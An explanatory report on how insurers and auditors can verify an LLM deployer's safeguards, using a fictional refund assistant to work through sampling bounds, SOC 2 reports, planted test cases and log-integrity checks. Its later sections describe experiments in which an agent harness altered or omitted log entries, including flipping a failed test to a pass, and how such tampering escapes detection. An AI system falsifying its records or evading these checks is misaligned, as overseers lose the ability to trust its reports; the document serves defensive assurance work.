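# Which LLM deployment safeguards an outsider can actually verify

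## What an outsider is asked to confirm about an LLM deployment

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text in reply to text. Companies use LLMs to answer customers, draft documents and search records, and increasingly to take actions such as changing a booking or paying a refund. The model provider is the company that trains the model and serves it over the internet, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the company that uses the model in its own product or work. It usually rents the model, then writes the model's instructions, links it to documents and payment systems, and builds the checks on what goes in and comes out. The users are the people who type the questions, often the deployer's customers.

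A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, catch or limit harm from an LLM deployment. Auditors and insurers call it a "control". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), a set of audit procedures from an industry body for cloud security, makes the company that builds an AI application responsible for the controls within its own infrastructure and the services it offers. Deployers tend to make the same few claims about these controls: they log conversations, filter outputs, ground answers in documents, pass hard cases to people and test with red teams. Each claim is a self-report until someone else checks it. An outside assessor is someone who works for a party other than the deployer and has to decide how much of these claims to believe, seeing only what the deployer hands over or what a test can reach.

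An insurer's underwriter has to decide whether to cover a risk, and at what price, before any loss has happened. Much of the evidence comes from an application form, a weak kind of evidence that has already troubled cyber insurers. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a form from Philadelphia Indemnity Insurance that asks applicants to estimate the share of their revenue that comes from "artificial intelligence software/services" and to disclose whether they produce original content with generative AI. The form doesn't meaningfully define either term. Even accurate answers can quickly become outdated, and a company can lose its claim or the whole policy over an inaccurate one. An underwriter who cannot tell a well-guarded system from a badly guarded one can charge both the same or refuse both. More than 60 property and casualty insurance groups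 have filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*.

An auditor signs an opinion that is relied on by people who will never see the system, including corporate customers. A bank that lets a supplier's assistant handle its clients' data will answer to those clients if something goes wrong. According to *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), a guide by a practising IT auditor, banks, healthcare organisations and large companies often require an independent report on a supplier's controls before sharing any data.

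A single audit of a model cannot serve everyone who rents it, because it leaves most of each deployer's statements unchecked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, argues that audits of the underlying models would give insurers a view of risks they otherwise cannot see. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops an assurance standard for AI systems that act on their own, addressed the limits of such audits in a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* treats provider certificates and model tests as useful inputs that cannot establish whether a particular deployment has the right configuration and controls. AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in selling assessments of deployments. Its argument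 is still sound, because a model provider cannot know what a given shop's refund policy is or whether anyone is reading the queue of difficult cases.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

The retailer in this example and all its figures are fictional. It runs a chat assistant, built on a rented model, that answers questions about returns, can search 400 pages of company policy and can pay refunds of up to 200 dollars. The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month. Each involves about five calls to the model, for instance to classify the request, phrase a search, draft a reply, decide on a refund and check the draft, which makes about a million calls a month. The assistant passes 4,000 of the conversations, or 2 per cent, to staff and completes the other 196,000 without an employee.

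No single mistake here is large, but if one in a thousand of the retailer's 200,000 monthly conversations ended in an undeserved refund of 200 dollars, the retailer would lose 40,000 dollars a month, and the 200 conversations responsible would be hard to spot. AIUC gives a similar example, an AI agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or picks the wrong payment tool. The evidence it would want includes the settings that limit which tools the agent can use and how much it can spend, records of the agent's tool calls, and results of an independent test in which someone tries to make the agent exceed its authority.

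### The five safeguards

- Logging means keeping a record of what goes into the model and what comes out. HITRUST, which runs a security assessment scheme, requires the exact input, its date and time, the user account, the place the request came from, the exact output and the version of the model.
- An output filter examines the model's text before a user sees it or another system acts on it, and can let it through, change it or stop it. The Cloud Security Alliance has the deployer "validate, filter, modify or block" output as necessary, and HITRUST gives personal phone numbers as an example of what a filter should keep from end users.
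- Retrieval grounding means that the system searches a set of documents, hands the passages it finds to the model along with the question, and instructs the model to answer from them. For the refund assistant the documents are the 400 policy pages, and an answer about the return period counts as grounded if a page supports it.
- Human escalation passes a conversation, or an action the model proposes, to a person. The person needs some power over the outcome: HITRUST looks for operators who can evaluate the model's outputs and intervene in actions it has started.
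- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, for example by talking the assistant into a refund that the policy forbids. It stops nothing by itself, so the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check both the findings and the improvements that followed from them.

For systems that take actions, AIUC wants the record to include, in addition to inputs and outputs, the passages retrieved, each tool call with its parameters and result, the permissions used, and any human approval or override. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning as evidence, because it may not match the steps that produced the action. If the refund assistant writes "customer is within the 30-day window" and pays out, someone can check the order date it looked up and the payment it triggered, but the sentence itself is an unverified explanation.

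### Presence, coverage, effect, persistence

Any of the five statements can be technically true even if the safeguard behind it provides little protection. To judge a statement, an assessor needs to establish the safeguard's presence, coverage, effect and persistence. Presence is whether the safeguard exists. Coverage is the share of traffic, users, languages and access routes it applies to. Effect is how often it works where it applies. Persistence is whether it stays in place, unchanged, after the check.

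Suppose the retailer's insurer wants to know whether the company filters the model's outputs, and the retailer truthfully answers yes. Its engineers did install a filter. They put it on the English web chat, which carries 60 per cent of conversations, and never got round to the phone app or the Spanish version, so 80,000 conversations a month go unfiltered. On the web chat the filter is good at catching insults and card numbers. It is poor at catching a reply that promises a refund against policy, which is the mistake most likely to cost money, and stops only three in ten of those. If such replies are equally common on every route, the share that the filter stops is coverage times effect:

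0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

So 82 per cent of the bad promises reach customers. The share could be even higher if people seeking undeserved refunds discover that the phone app, which has no filter, is easier to fool. Three weeks after the retailer signs the form, customers complain about blocked replies, and a developer switches the filter from blocking replies to only recording them. The filter now stops none of the bad promises, although it still exists and nobody has lied to the insurer.

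Existing assessment schemes check somewhat more than whether a safeguard is present. HITRUST assessors examine each requirement on five levels: whether the company has a policy, has a procedure, has implemented the safeguard, measures it, and manages the problems it finds. They test implementation on a sample where possible. The measurement level comes closest to testing effect, but there assessors check whether the company has a measure, and a company could carefully measure a filter that works poorly. Assessors check coverage mainly when the requirement's wording calls for it, as in a rule to log "all" inputs. HITRUST also expects filters to be monitored at least monthly to ensure they are operating as expected, which bears on persistence.

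Persistence is harder to confirm for an LLM system than for most software, partly because some changes happen outside the deployer's organization. The reinsurer RGA points out that model providers usually update their models periodically, and that a model may give slightly different answers to the same question even without an update. Both make it difficult to evaluate a system's accuracy and consistency. The deployer can also change the instructions, the documents, the spending limits or the rules for calling in a person.

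### Design, and operation over a period

Auditors faced a version of this problem long before LLMs, and they judge a control's design separately from its operation. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when people and machines carried it out as written. Whether they actually carried it out that way is a question of operation. *Communications About Control Deficiencies in an Audit of Financial Statements*, from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, defines a design deficiency as a necessary control that is missing or an existing one that would fall short of its objective even if it ran as intended. The fictional retailer's assistant cannot pay refunds above 200 dollars, so a rule that staff must approve every refund above 500 would be deficient in design because the assistant would never trigger it. A rule that staff must approve every refund above 150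 dollars might be well designed and still fail in operation if nobody staffed the queue in December.

The best-known report built on this distinction is the SOC 2, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security, and it can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design and implementation of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers their design and operation over a period, which Pierce puts at 3 to 12 months. He doubts that three months add much to a Type 1, and his firm recommends at least six. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report contains the company's description of its system, a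 written assertion by its management, the auditor's opinion, and a description of the auditor's tests and their results.

The test results are often the most informative part. In Pierce's mock entry, a company's control is to remove a departing employee's access to production systems within one business day. The auditor picks 25 people from the list of everyone who left during the period and compares the date each person left with the date their account closed. Two of them kept their access for 9 and 16 days after leaving. A Type 1 report would have described the same control without testing whether it operated. Many reports with a clean overall opinion contain a few exceptions like these, so Pierce advises customers to read them as well as the opinion.

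For the five safeguards, a Type 1 report can establish presence on one day and give a professional's view of the design. A Type 2 report can also establish persistence, but only within its period. For the months after that, the customer may get a "bridge letter", a statement by management and therefore another self-report. Both reports are least suited to establishing effect. Closing an account achieves its purpose once it is done, but a filter can run on every reply for twelve months and still miss most of what it was meant to catch, and nobody can tell from its design how much it will miss. If the retailer describes its control as "the filter scans each reply", records of scanning may well satisfy an auditor even if nobody has measured the catch rate.

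A SOC 2 report also might not cover an LLM safeguard at all. Pierce stresses that the criteria are general and that each company designs its own controls to meet them, so two valid reports can look very different. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors who receive such a report to check whether its scope included AI-specific risks. This may improve. *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast announcement from the accounting firm KPMG, describes forthcoming changes to the criteria that should cover AI.

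The reports also vary in quality. The AICPA has warned accountants who review other firms' work about SOC 2 engagements that used identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Pierce once opened a supplier's "SOC 2" and found a system description, a list of controls and management's assertion that it met them, but no auditor's opinion. The supplier had put the document together itself.

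AIUC proposes applying the auditors' wording directly to AI. An assessor would judge whether the controls for one defined use and configuration are "suitably designed and, where applicable, operating effectively" within an approved operating envelope. The envelope consists of the tasks, users, data, tools and limits that the deployer has authorised. The opinion would therefore apply to the refund assistant as the retailer runs it, with its 200-dollar limit and its 400 pages, and a change to either would be a reason to reassess it. The assessor would still have to decide what "effectively" means for a safeguard that works only some of the time.

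An underwriter may also have trouble getting the report. A SOC 2 is meant for people who know the system well enough to interpret the findings. The examples in *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* include current and prospective customers, business partners and regulators, but not insurers. Companies can publish a shorter version, the SOC 3, which includes the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed controls and test results.

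## Getting enough access and drawing the sample

An underwriter who cannot get a SOC 2 report, or gets one that leaves out the LLM, has to collect evidence directly from the deployer. The type of evidence and who selected it determine what it can prove.

### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, ranks four ways to test a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the control's step and compares the result with the record. Under the standard, asking alone does not provide enough evidence to conclude that a control works.

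Some public buyers of AI question vendors through a form, much as insurers question applicants. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about how their system works and how they tested it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. The agencies wanted the forms for due diligence, while vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that buyers needed, partly because vendors worried about legal risk and competitors. The coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete and left each government to judge the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting a conversation. Insurance applicants have more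 to lose from a false answer, but insurers usually penalise them only after a loss has occurred.

An LLM deployment offers more kinds of evidence than the auditors' list. Roughly from weakest to strongest, this is what each can establish:

| Evidence | Presence | Coverage | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Claimed | Claimed | No | No |
| Policy documents | Intended | Intended | No | No |
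| Querying from outside | Sometimes, by inference | Only routes tested | For the whole system, not one safeguard | Only if repeated |
| Exported records | Yes, if genuine | Yes, if complete | Partly, if someone judges the outcomes | For the period they span |
| Read access to configuration and code | Yes | Mostly | No | On the day, plus any change history |
| Re-performance and planted cases | Yes | Only routes tested | Yes | Only if repeated |
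| Hardware attestation | Which software is running | Only machines included | No | While the statements continue |

A planted case is a test input with a known correct outcome that the assessor puts into the live system. For the fictional refund assistant, the assessor could place an order, wait 45 days and ask for a refund that the policy allows only within 30. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a processor saying which software is running on it. It comes last because it is the hardest to fake, but it only identifies the software, and a correctly attested filter can still miss seven in ten bad promises.

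No single row fills all four columns, so an assessor has to combine rows. Reading the configuration may reveal within an hour that nobody attached the filter to the phone app, which a thousand queries to the web chat would never show. The assessor can then use planted cases to measure how much the filter catches where it does run. The PCAOB also recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the final record. Following one phone-app refund from the customer's message to the payment would also expose the missing filter.

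### How far inside the assessor needs to see

By early 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models had mostly relied on black-box access, which let auditors send inputs and read outputs but see nothing in between. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is not enough. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. The results also depend on which inputs the auditors think of, and a company that knows the tests can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

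Their most relevant point for a deployer's safeguards is that black-box access doesn't let an assessor test the parts of a system separately. Suppose an assessor asks the refund assistant for 100 forbidden refunds and gets 100 refusals. The filter may have stopped them all, or the model may have refused by itself while the filter was switched off. A customer would see no difference, but it matters to the insurer because, if the filter is off, the provider's next model update could end the refusals.

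Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the intermediate values it computes. Auditors can then calculate, instead of guessing, which changes to an input bring the model closer to failing. They can also train the model further to see whether harmful abilities resurface. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. Grey-box access is partial access to the internals.

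*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works regardless of the system's internals, and carries less risk than deeper access. Querying an AI system repeatedly is also easy. The two papers conflict less than their emphasis suggests, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But the second paper goes too far in treating black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A deployer can route a known test account to a more careful configuration, so an assessor should use ordinary customer accounts where the contract allows it.

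A deployer that rents a model cannot give an assessor white-box access, because the provider keeps the weights. But it can give nearly everything in the outside-the-box category, and it can let the assessor switch the filter on and off in a test copy of the system. For the five safeguards, this access is probably more useful than white-box access.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses access with a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust.

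- AAL-1, limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars. Auditors query several versions of one system, switch its safety classifiers on and off, read some internal documents and interview key staff. They can catch glaring gaps, but they take the company's statements largely at face value.
- AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and might cost a million dollars or more. Auditors get grey-box access, logs, decision records and past incidents, and can remove any safeguard to examine it. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the system they examined is the one in use. This should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a sophisticated fraud could survive it.
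- AAL-3, high assurance, is a multi-year engagement with white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any process. It should detect most concealment.
- AAL-4, very high assurance, aims to detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. It calls for hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. Either of the two top levels could cost several million dollars a year.

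The cost figures are loose estimates. The paper, written in January 2026, describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time and explicitly excludes companies that only deploy other people's models. The retailer would have little use for the full scheme because even the cheapest audit costs more than seven months of the 40,000-dollar losses in the earlier example. Much of the scheme also concerns hidden training runs, which a retailer doesn't have.

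Several of the paper's ideas still apply here. An assessor's report on a deployer should state what the assessor verified and what it accepted on the company's word. Repeating a sample of the deployer's own tests takes little work and catches selective reporting. The paper also describes the risk of "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. Examining only the retailer's English web chat could make its systems look safer than they are.

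It claims that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems too strong for this purpose. An assessor can measure how often the refund assistant pays out wrongly without knowing how the model was trained, although the result may not hold after a model update.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Deployers have reasons to refuse access, since their instructions to the model may be valuable and a list of filter rules would help people get around the filters. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort what an auditor might see into four tiers, from policies and organisation charts through system documentation and staff interviews to logs and code. They accept that the technical tier gives better assurance but also increases the security risk.

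Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have handled this for decades. An auditor can run tests through an interface that returns results without releasing the underlying files, or work on the company's premises, as inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality clauses and professional rules add legal consequences. They also suggest that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from competitors. This reply is convincing for a deployer's settings, because the assessor can read them on the deployer's own screen and take away only notes. It is less complete for model internals, since Casper and colleagues themselves call the design of flexible, comprehensive and secure interfaces an open problem.

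Privacy is harder to protect because the secrets in the conversations belong to customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to "clean rooms", isolated environments that companies use during mergers to let outsiders analyse confidential data. Sampling also limits how much the assessor sees, since reading 300 of 200,000 conversations exposes 0.15 per cent of them. The deployer can mask names and addresses, provided the assessor compares a few masked conversations with the originals on site. Planted cases need not involve real customers.

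Reading and checking a conversation might take three minutes, so 300 would take 15 hours and 3,000 would take 150. That time can be justified for a large policy but is hard to justify for a small one. If a deployer refuses access without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. An underwriter can do the same by charging more or by treating the safeguard as absent.

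### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the assessor draws 300 of the refund assistant's 200,000 monthly conversations at random, reads them and finds no failures. The failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that one random conversation is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the rate for which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance:

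(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This p is the 95 per cent upper bound. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 300, the exact formula gives 0.99 per cent and the shortcut gives 1 per cent. One per cent of 200,000 is 2,000, so 300 clean conversations are compatible with about 2,000 failures a month. If every failure were an undeserved refund of 200 dollars, the refunds would total 400,000 dollars a month.

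Showing that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean conversations, and that rate would still allow 200 bad refunds a month. A sample of 25, the size in Pierce's mock SOC 2 entry, would leave a bound of 11 per cent if all 25 were clean. That may be tolerable for closing departed employees' accounts, but for the assistant it would mean up to 22,600 failed conversations a month.

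A deployer with 20,000 conversations a month needs nearly the same sample size as a larger one to establish the same percentage, so the check is a greater burden on small companies. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

The bound holds only if the reader recognises every failure. A wrong refund can look correct until someone checks the order date, and if the reader misses half of such cases, the true bound doubles to 2 per cent. The assessor should therefore write down what counts as a failure, and which records to consult, before reading anything. The bound also covers only the month the sample came from, so it would be no guide to the failure rate if a new trick spread among customers the next month.

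A random sample of 300 conversations would include only about six that go to staff. Even if the assessor found no failures in those six, the upper bound on the failure rate for such conversations would be nearly 40 per cent. To cover rare cases, the assessor should draw separate samples from the conversations that go to staff, the refunds paid and each route into the system.

An assessor can learn more from the same effort by planting cases. Suppose 2,000 conversations a month are attempts to get an undeserved refund. A random sample of 300 conversations would contain about three of them. If the assessor instead plants 300 such attempts and the assistant refuses them all, the 1 per cent bound applies to the attempts themselves, so at most about 20 of the 2,000 should succeed each month. This holds only if the planted attempts resemble the real ones, which is a large assumption when real customers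 are inventive.

### Why the assessor must choose

This arithmetic doesn't work if the deployer picks the conversations. Even if one in ten of the assistant's conversations went wrong, 180,000 clean ones would remain each month, and the retailer could hand over 300 of them without forging anything. An honest company can also bias the sample by accident, for example if an engineer exports a quiet week or leaves out conversations with an open complaint because another team is handling them.

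In a safer procedure, the deployer first fixes a list of every conversation number in the period. The assessor draws numbers at random from the list only after it is fixed, and the deployer has a short time to produce those records. Any conversation it cannot produce counts as a failure. This works only if the list is complete, which needs a separate check. The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year, so that companies cannot predict them.

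### New York City's Local Law 144

Sometimes outsiders don't even have a list to sample from. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. They must also post the results and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

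Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the missing reports reflected widespread disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this test, so two employers with the same tool can reach different answers. An employer with no posted report might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, or might be withholding an embarrassing result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* uses its title as the term for this situation, in which a missing report does not prove a violation and researchers cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance.

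The reports that employers did post may also overrepresent tools with good results. They contained 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators usually start to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

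In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 posted bias audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Besides re-performing the reviews, the staff used planted cases by making test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had a formal workbook for investigations, but its reviewers had not used it, so an assessor who read only the procedures would have formed a good impression of the department.

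The choice of companies was a further weakness. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed employers with published audits. Even a flawless review of that list would have missed every employer that had posted nothing. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is not very reassuring because most test complaints failed to reach it. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a way to find violations other than through complaints.

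An insurance form that asks whether a company "uses AI to make decisions" also lets the applicant decide which systems count. The underwriter can limit that discretion by asking for a list of every system that calls a model, with the company's reasons for considering any of them out of scope. The underwriter can then pick a few of the excluded systems to inspect.

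## Checking that logs are complete and unaltered

A random sample of conversations is only as reliable as the log it comes from. A company's claim that it logs everything is one of the easier claims to check, because other companies keep records of some of the same events. The model provider counts the calls it serves, and the payment company records each refund.

### What a useful log holds

For the fictional refund assistant, each conversation's record should include these fields:

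| Field | What an assessor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Input | What the customer asked for |
| Output | What the customer read, and any draft that the filter changed |
| Retrieved passages | Whether the policy text given to the model supports the answer |
| Tool calls, with details and results | Which order the assistant looked up and how much it paid |
| Model version and prompt version (the prompt is the deployer's standing instructions) | Which configuration produced the reply |
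| Filter verdict | Whether the filter ran, and with what result |
| Human action | Who approved, changed or refused a refund |
| Time of each step | The order of events, and how long a reviewer spent on a case |

A log can have an entry for every event and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an action appears in the record from whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that reads only "refund tool called" records the action, but nobody can tell whether the refund was correct without the amount and the order number.

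Nian and colleagues also found that existing tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct steps. Suppose the assistant tries to refund 250 dollars, is blocked by its 200-dollar limit, and then pays two refunds of 125 dollars. If the log omits the blocked attempt, the two payments look routine.

Logs tend to have the least detail about what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions miss many failures in how people delegate work to a system and oversee it. Ojewale (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, proposes keeping approvals and waivers in the same record as technical events, so that a reader can see who authorised a new prompt as well as when it took effect.

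### Why reading the log will not reveal a gap

The harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, usually also writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents, which are LLM systems that take actions. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

Logs can have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and all 19 logs looked complete.

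Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting altered records. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and mixed them with the originals. One model identified 49 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another identified 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals. A majority vote of human readers identified 37 per cent of the altered records.

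Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no one can confirm a statement such as "all refunds were within policy" from the log alone. Suppose a log shows two refunds, both within policy. These may have been the only refunds, or the assistant may also have paid a third, against policy, that the log omitted. The log is identical in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer to both, even though the statement is true only in the first. A log that contains a forbidden refund can disprove the statement, but confirming it requires a record that the deployer does not write.

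### Comparing the log with outside records

As with a sample, the assessor should set the terms before opening the records. Zhao's terms also include exactly what the statement covers and who writes each record. For the retailer, the statement might be that every call the refund assistant made to the model in March has a log entry. The assessor would check the log against an outside record, the model provider's bill, and reject the statement if more than 0.1 per cent of billed calls remained unexplained.

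Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, so the assessor may also need the account's usage report, which counts calls. It is safer to watch the deployer download this report from the provider's website than to accept a spreadsheet by email. Suppose the log contains 1,000,000 calls and the provider billed 1,030,000:

1,030,000 − 1,000,000 = 30,000

30,000 / 1,030,000 ≈ 2.9%

So 2.9 per cent of the billed calls have no log entry. There are several innocent explanations, each of which the deployer should be able to document:

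- The software sent a call again after a timeout, and the log kept only the successful attempt.
- The harness rejected a reply and did not record it, as SWE-agent does.
- Developers ran tests on the same account.
- Another of the retailer's products uses the account.
- The provider and the retailer end the month in different time zones.

If nobody can explain the 30,000 calls, they could be 6,000 whole conversations missing from the log, at five calls each. That possibility weakens any conclusion drawn from a sample of the log. Finding no failures in a sample of 300 put the upper bound at 1 per cent, or about 2,000 of the 200,000 logged conversations. But the 6,000 missing conversations could all be failures, which raises the upper bound to 8,000 out of 206,000, or 3.9 per cent.

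Totals can match even when the log is incomplete, because 20,000 duplicate entries would offset 20,000 missing calls. The assessor should therefore match individual calls by the provider's identification numbers where these are available. The bill can also be wrong. Du and Feng (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, note that a bill can count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another, and *Token Inflation* (2026) finds that outsiders struggle to audit bills because the provider controls the evidence. An unreliable bill is a smaller problem here than in a dispute over price, because a dishonest provider would normally overcount. That would make the log look less complete than it is, giving the deployer a strong reason to object.

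More seriously, a bill covers only one account, so calls through a second account, another provider or a model on the retailer's own machines would not appear on it. The assessor can ask the finance department for a record of all payments to model providers and check which addresses the code calls.

Dai and colleagues tested a more detailed comparison. They recorded the traffic between harness and model, the processes the harness started and the files it changed, then compared these outside records with the harness's own. An event found only in the outside record had been omitted from the harness's record, and one found only in the harness's record had been fabricated or rewritten. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier round, also with rules fixed in advance, it had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered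 records, mostly because of one harmless kind of mismatch. An assessor should expect to spend time sorting out similar false alarms with a new system.

A deployer that keeps the outside record itself could still rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore also retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. Their tests involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the catch rates may not apply to customer service. The method should still work there, since it does not depend on what the conversations are about.

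A perfect match with the provider's copies would not prove that the refunds were right. In one of the experiments, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of model traffic also showed a pass. The change could be detected only from the separate record of what the computer had done. For refunds, the equivalent is the payment company's record. The assessor should check that every refund paid has a log entry and that every refund logged has a matching payment.

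A mismatch may still be hard to interpret. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's log passes every tampering test and lists three emails, but the mail system shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The retailer can avoid this ambiguity by giving the assistant its own payment-system login, which no employee or other program uses.

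### Planted conversations and a comparison of routes

Next, the assessor can talk to the assistant as an ordinary customer, keep a transcript, and later ask the deployer for its records of the conversations. The request should give the account and the time but not what was said, so that nobody can use it to write a missing entry. The assessor then compares each entry with the transcript and checks that it contains all the fields in the table.

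If the deployer failed to log 2.9 per cent of conversations at random, the chance that all 100 planted ones would turn up in the log is

(1 − 0.029)^100 ≈ 0.05

Planting 100 conversations would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing the problem if the gaps were random, but they often aren't. If the phone app logs nothing, 100 conversations planted through the web chat will all appear intact in the logs, and the test won't reveal the gap.

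The assessor should therefore plant conversations on every route and compare each route's logs with outside counts. If the retailer uses a separate access key for each route, the provider's usage report may show the calls for each. Suppose 30,000 of the 1,030,000 billed calls are missing from the logs, and all of them came from the Spanish version, which made 90,000 calls. The gap is 2.9 per cent of all traffic but a third of the Spanish traffic. A deployer without separate keys can compare the number of logged conversations on each route with the web server's or app's count of chats opened. These counts are weaker evidence because the deployer keeps them, although a different team usually does so for a different purpose.

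### Showing that nobody changed the log later

A complete log is little help if the deployer can edit it after a loss, when it has the most reason to do so. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. A change of one character produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses a chain that works as follows:

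1. The software gives each log entry a sequence number, starting from a fixed initial hash.
2. It computes the entry's hash from the previous entry's hash, the sequence number and the entry's content: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ).
3. At regular times, such as every night, the deployer lodges the latest hash with a third party, which records when it arrived.
4. The assessor later recomputes the whole chain and compares the result with the third party's copy.

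If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A third party must hold a copy of the hashes, because otherwise the deployer could edit the entry, recompute its hash and all the later ones, and present a chain with no visible break. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log alone. It proposes putting the hashes on a blockchain but accepts that a timestamping service could work too. For an insurance policy, emailing the latest hash to the underwriter every night would probably be enough.

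Tamper-evident logging relies on older methods and adds little delay. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that checked each action before it ran and wrote a tamper-evident record of it.

A match with the third party's copy of the hash proves that nobody has changed the entries since the deployer deposited it. Entries written after the last deposit can still be changed, so a nightly schedule leaves up to a day of entries exposed. A match does not prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them, or that every event was logged. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness, then made the harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.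 The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design for agents, excludes completeness from its goals.

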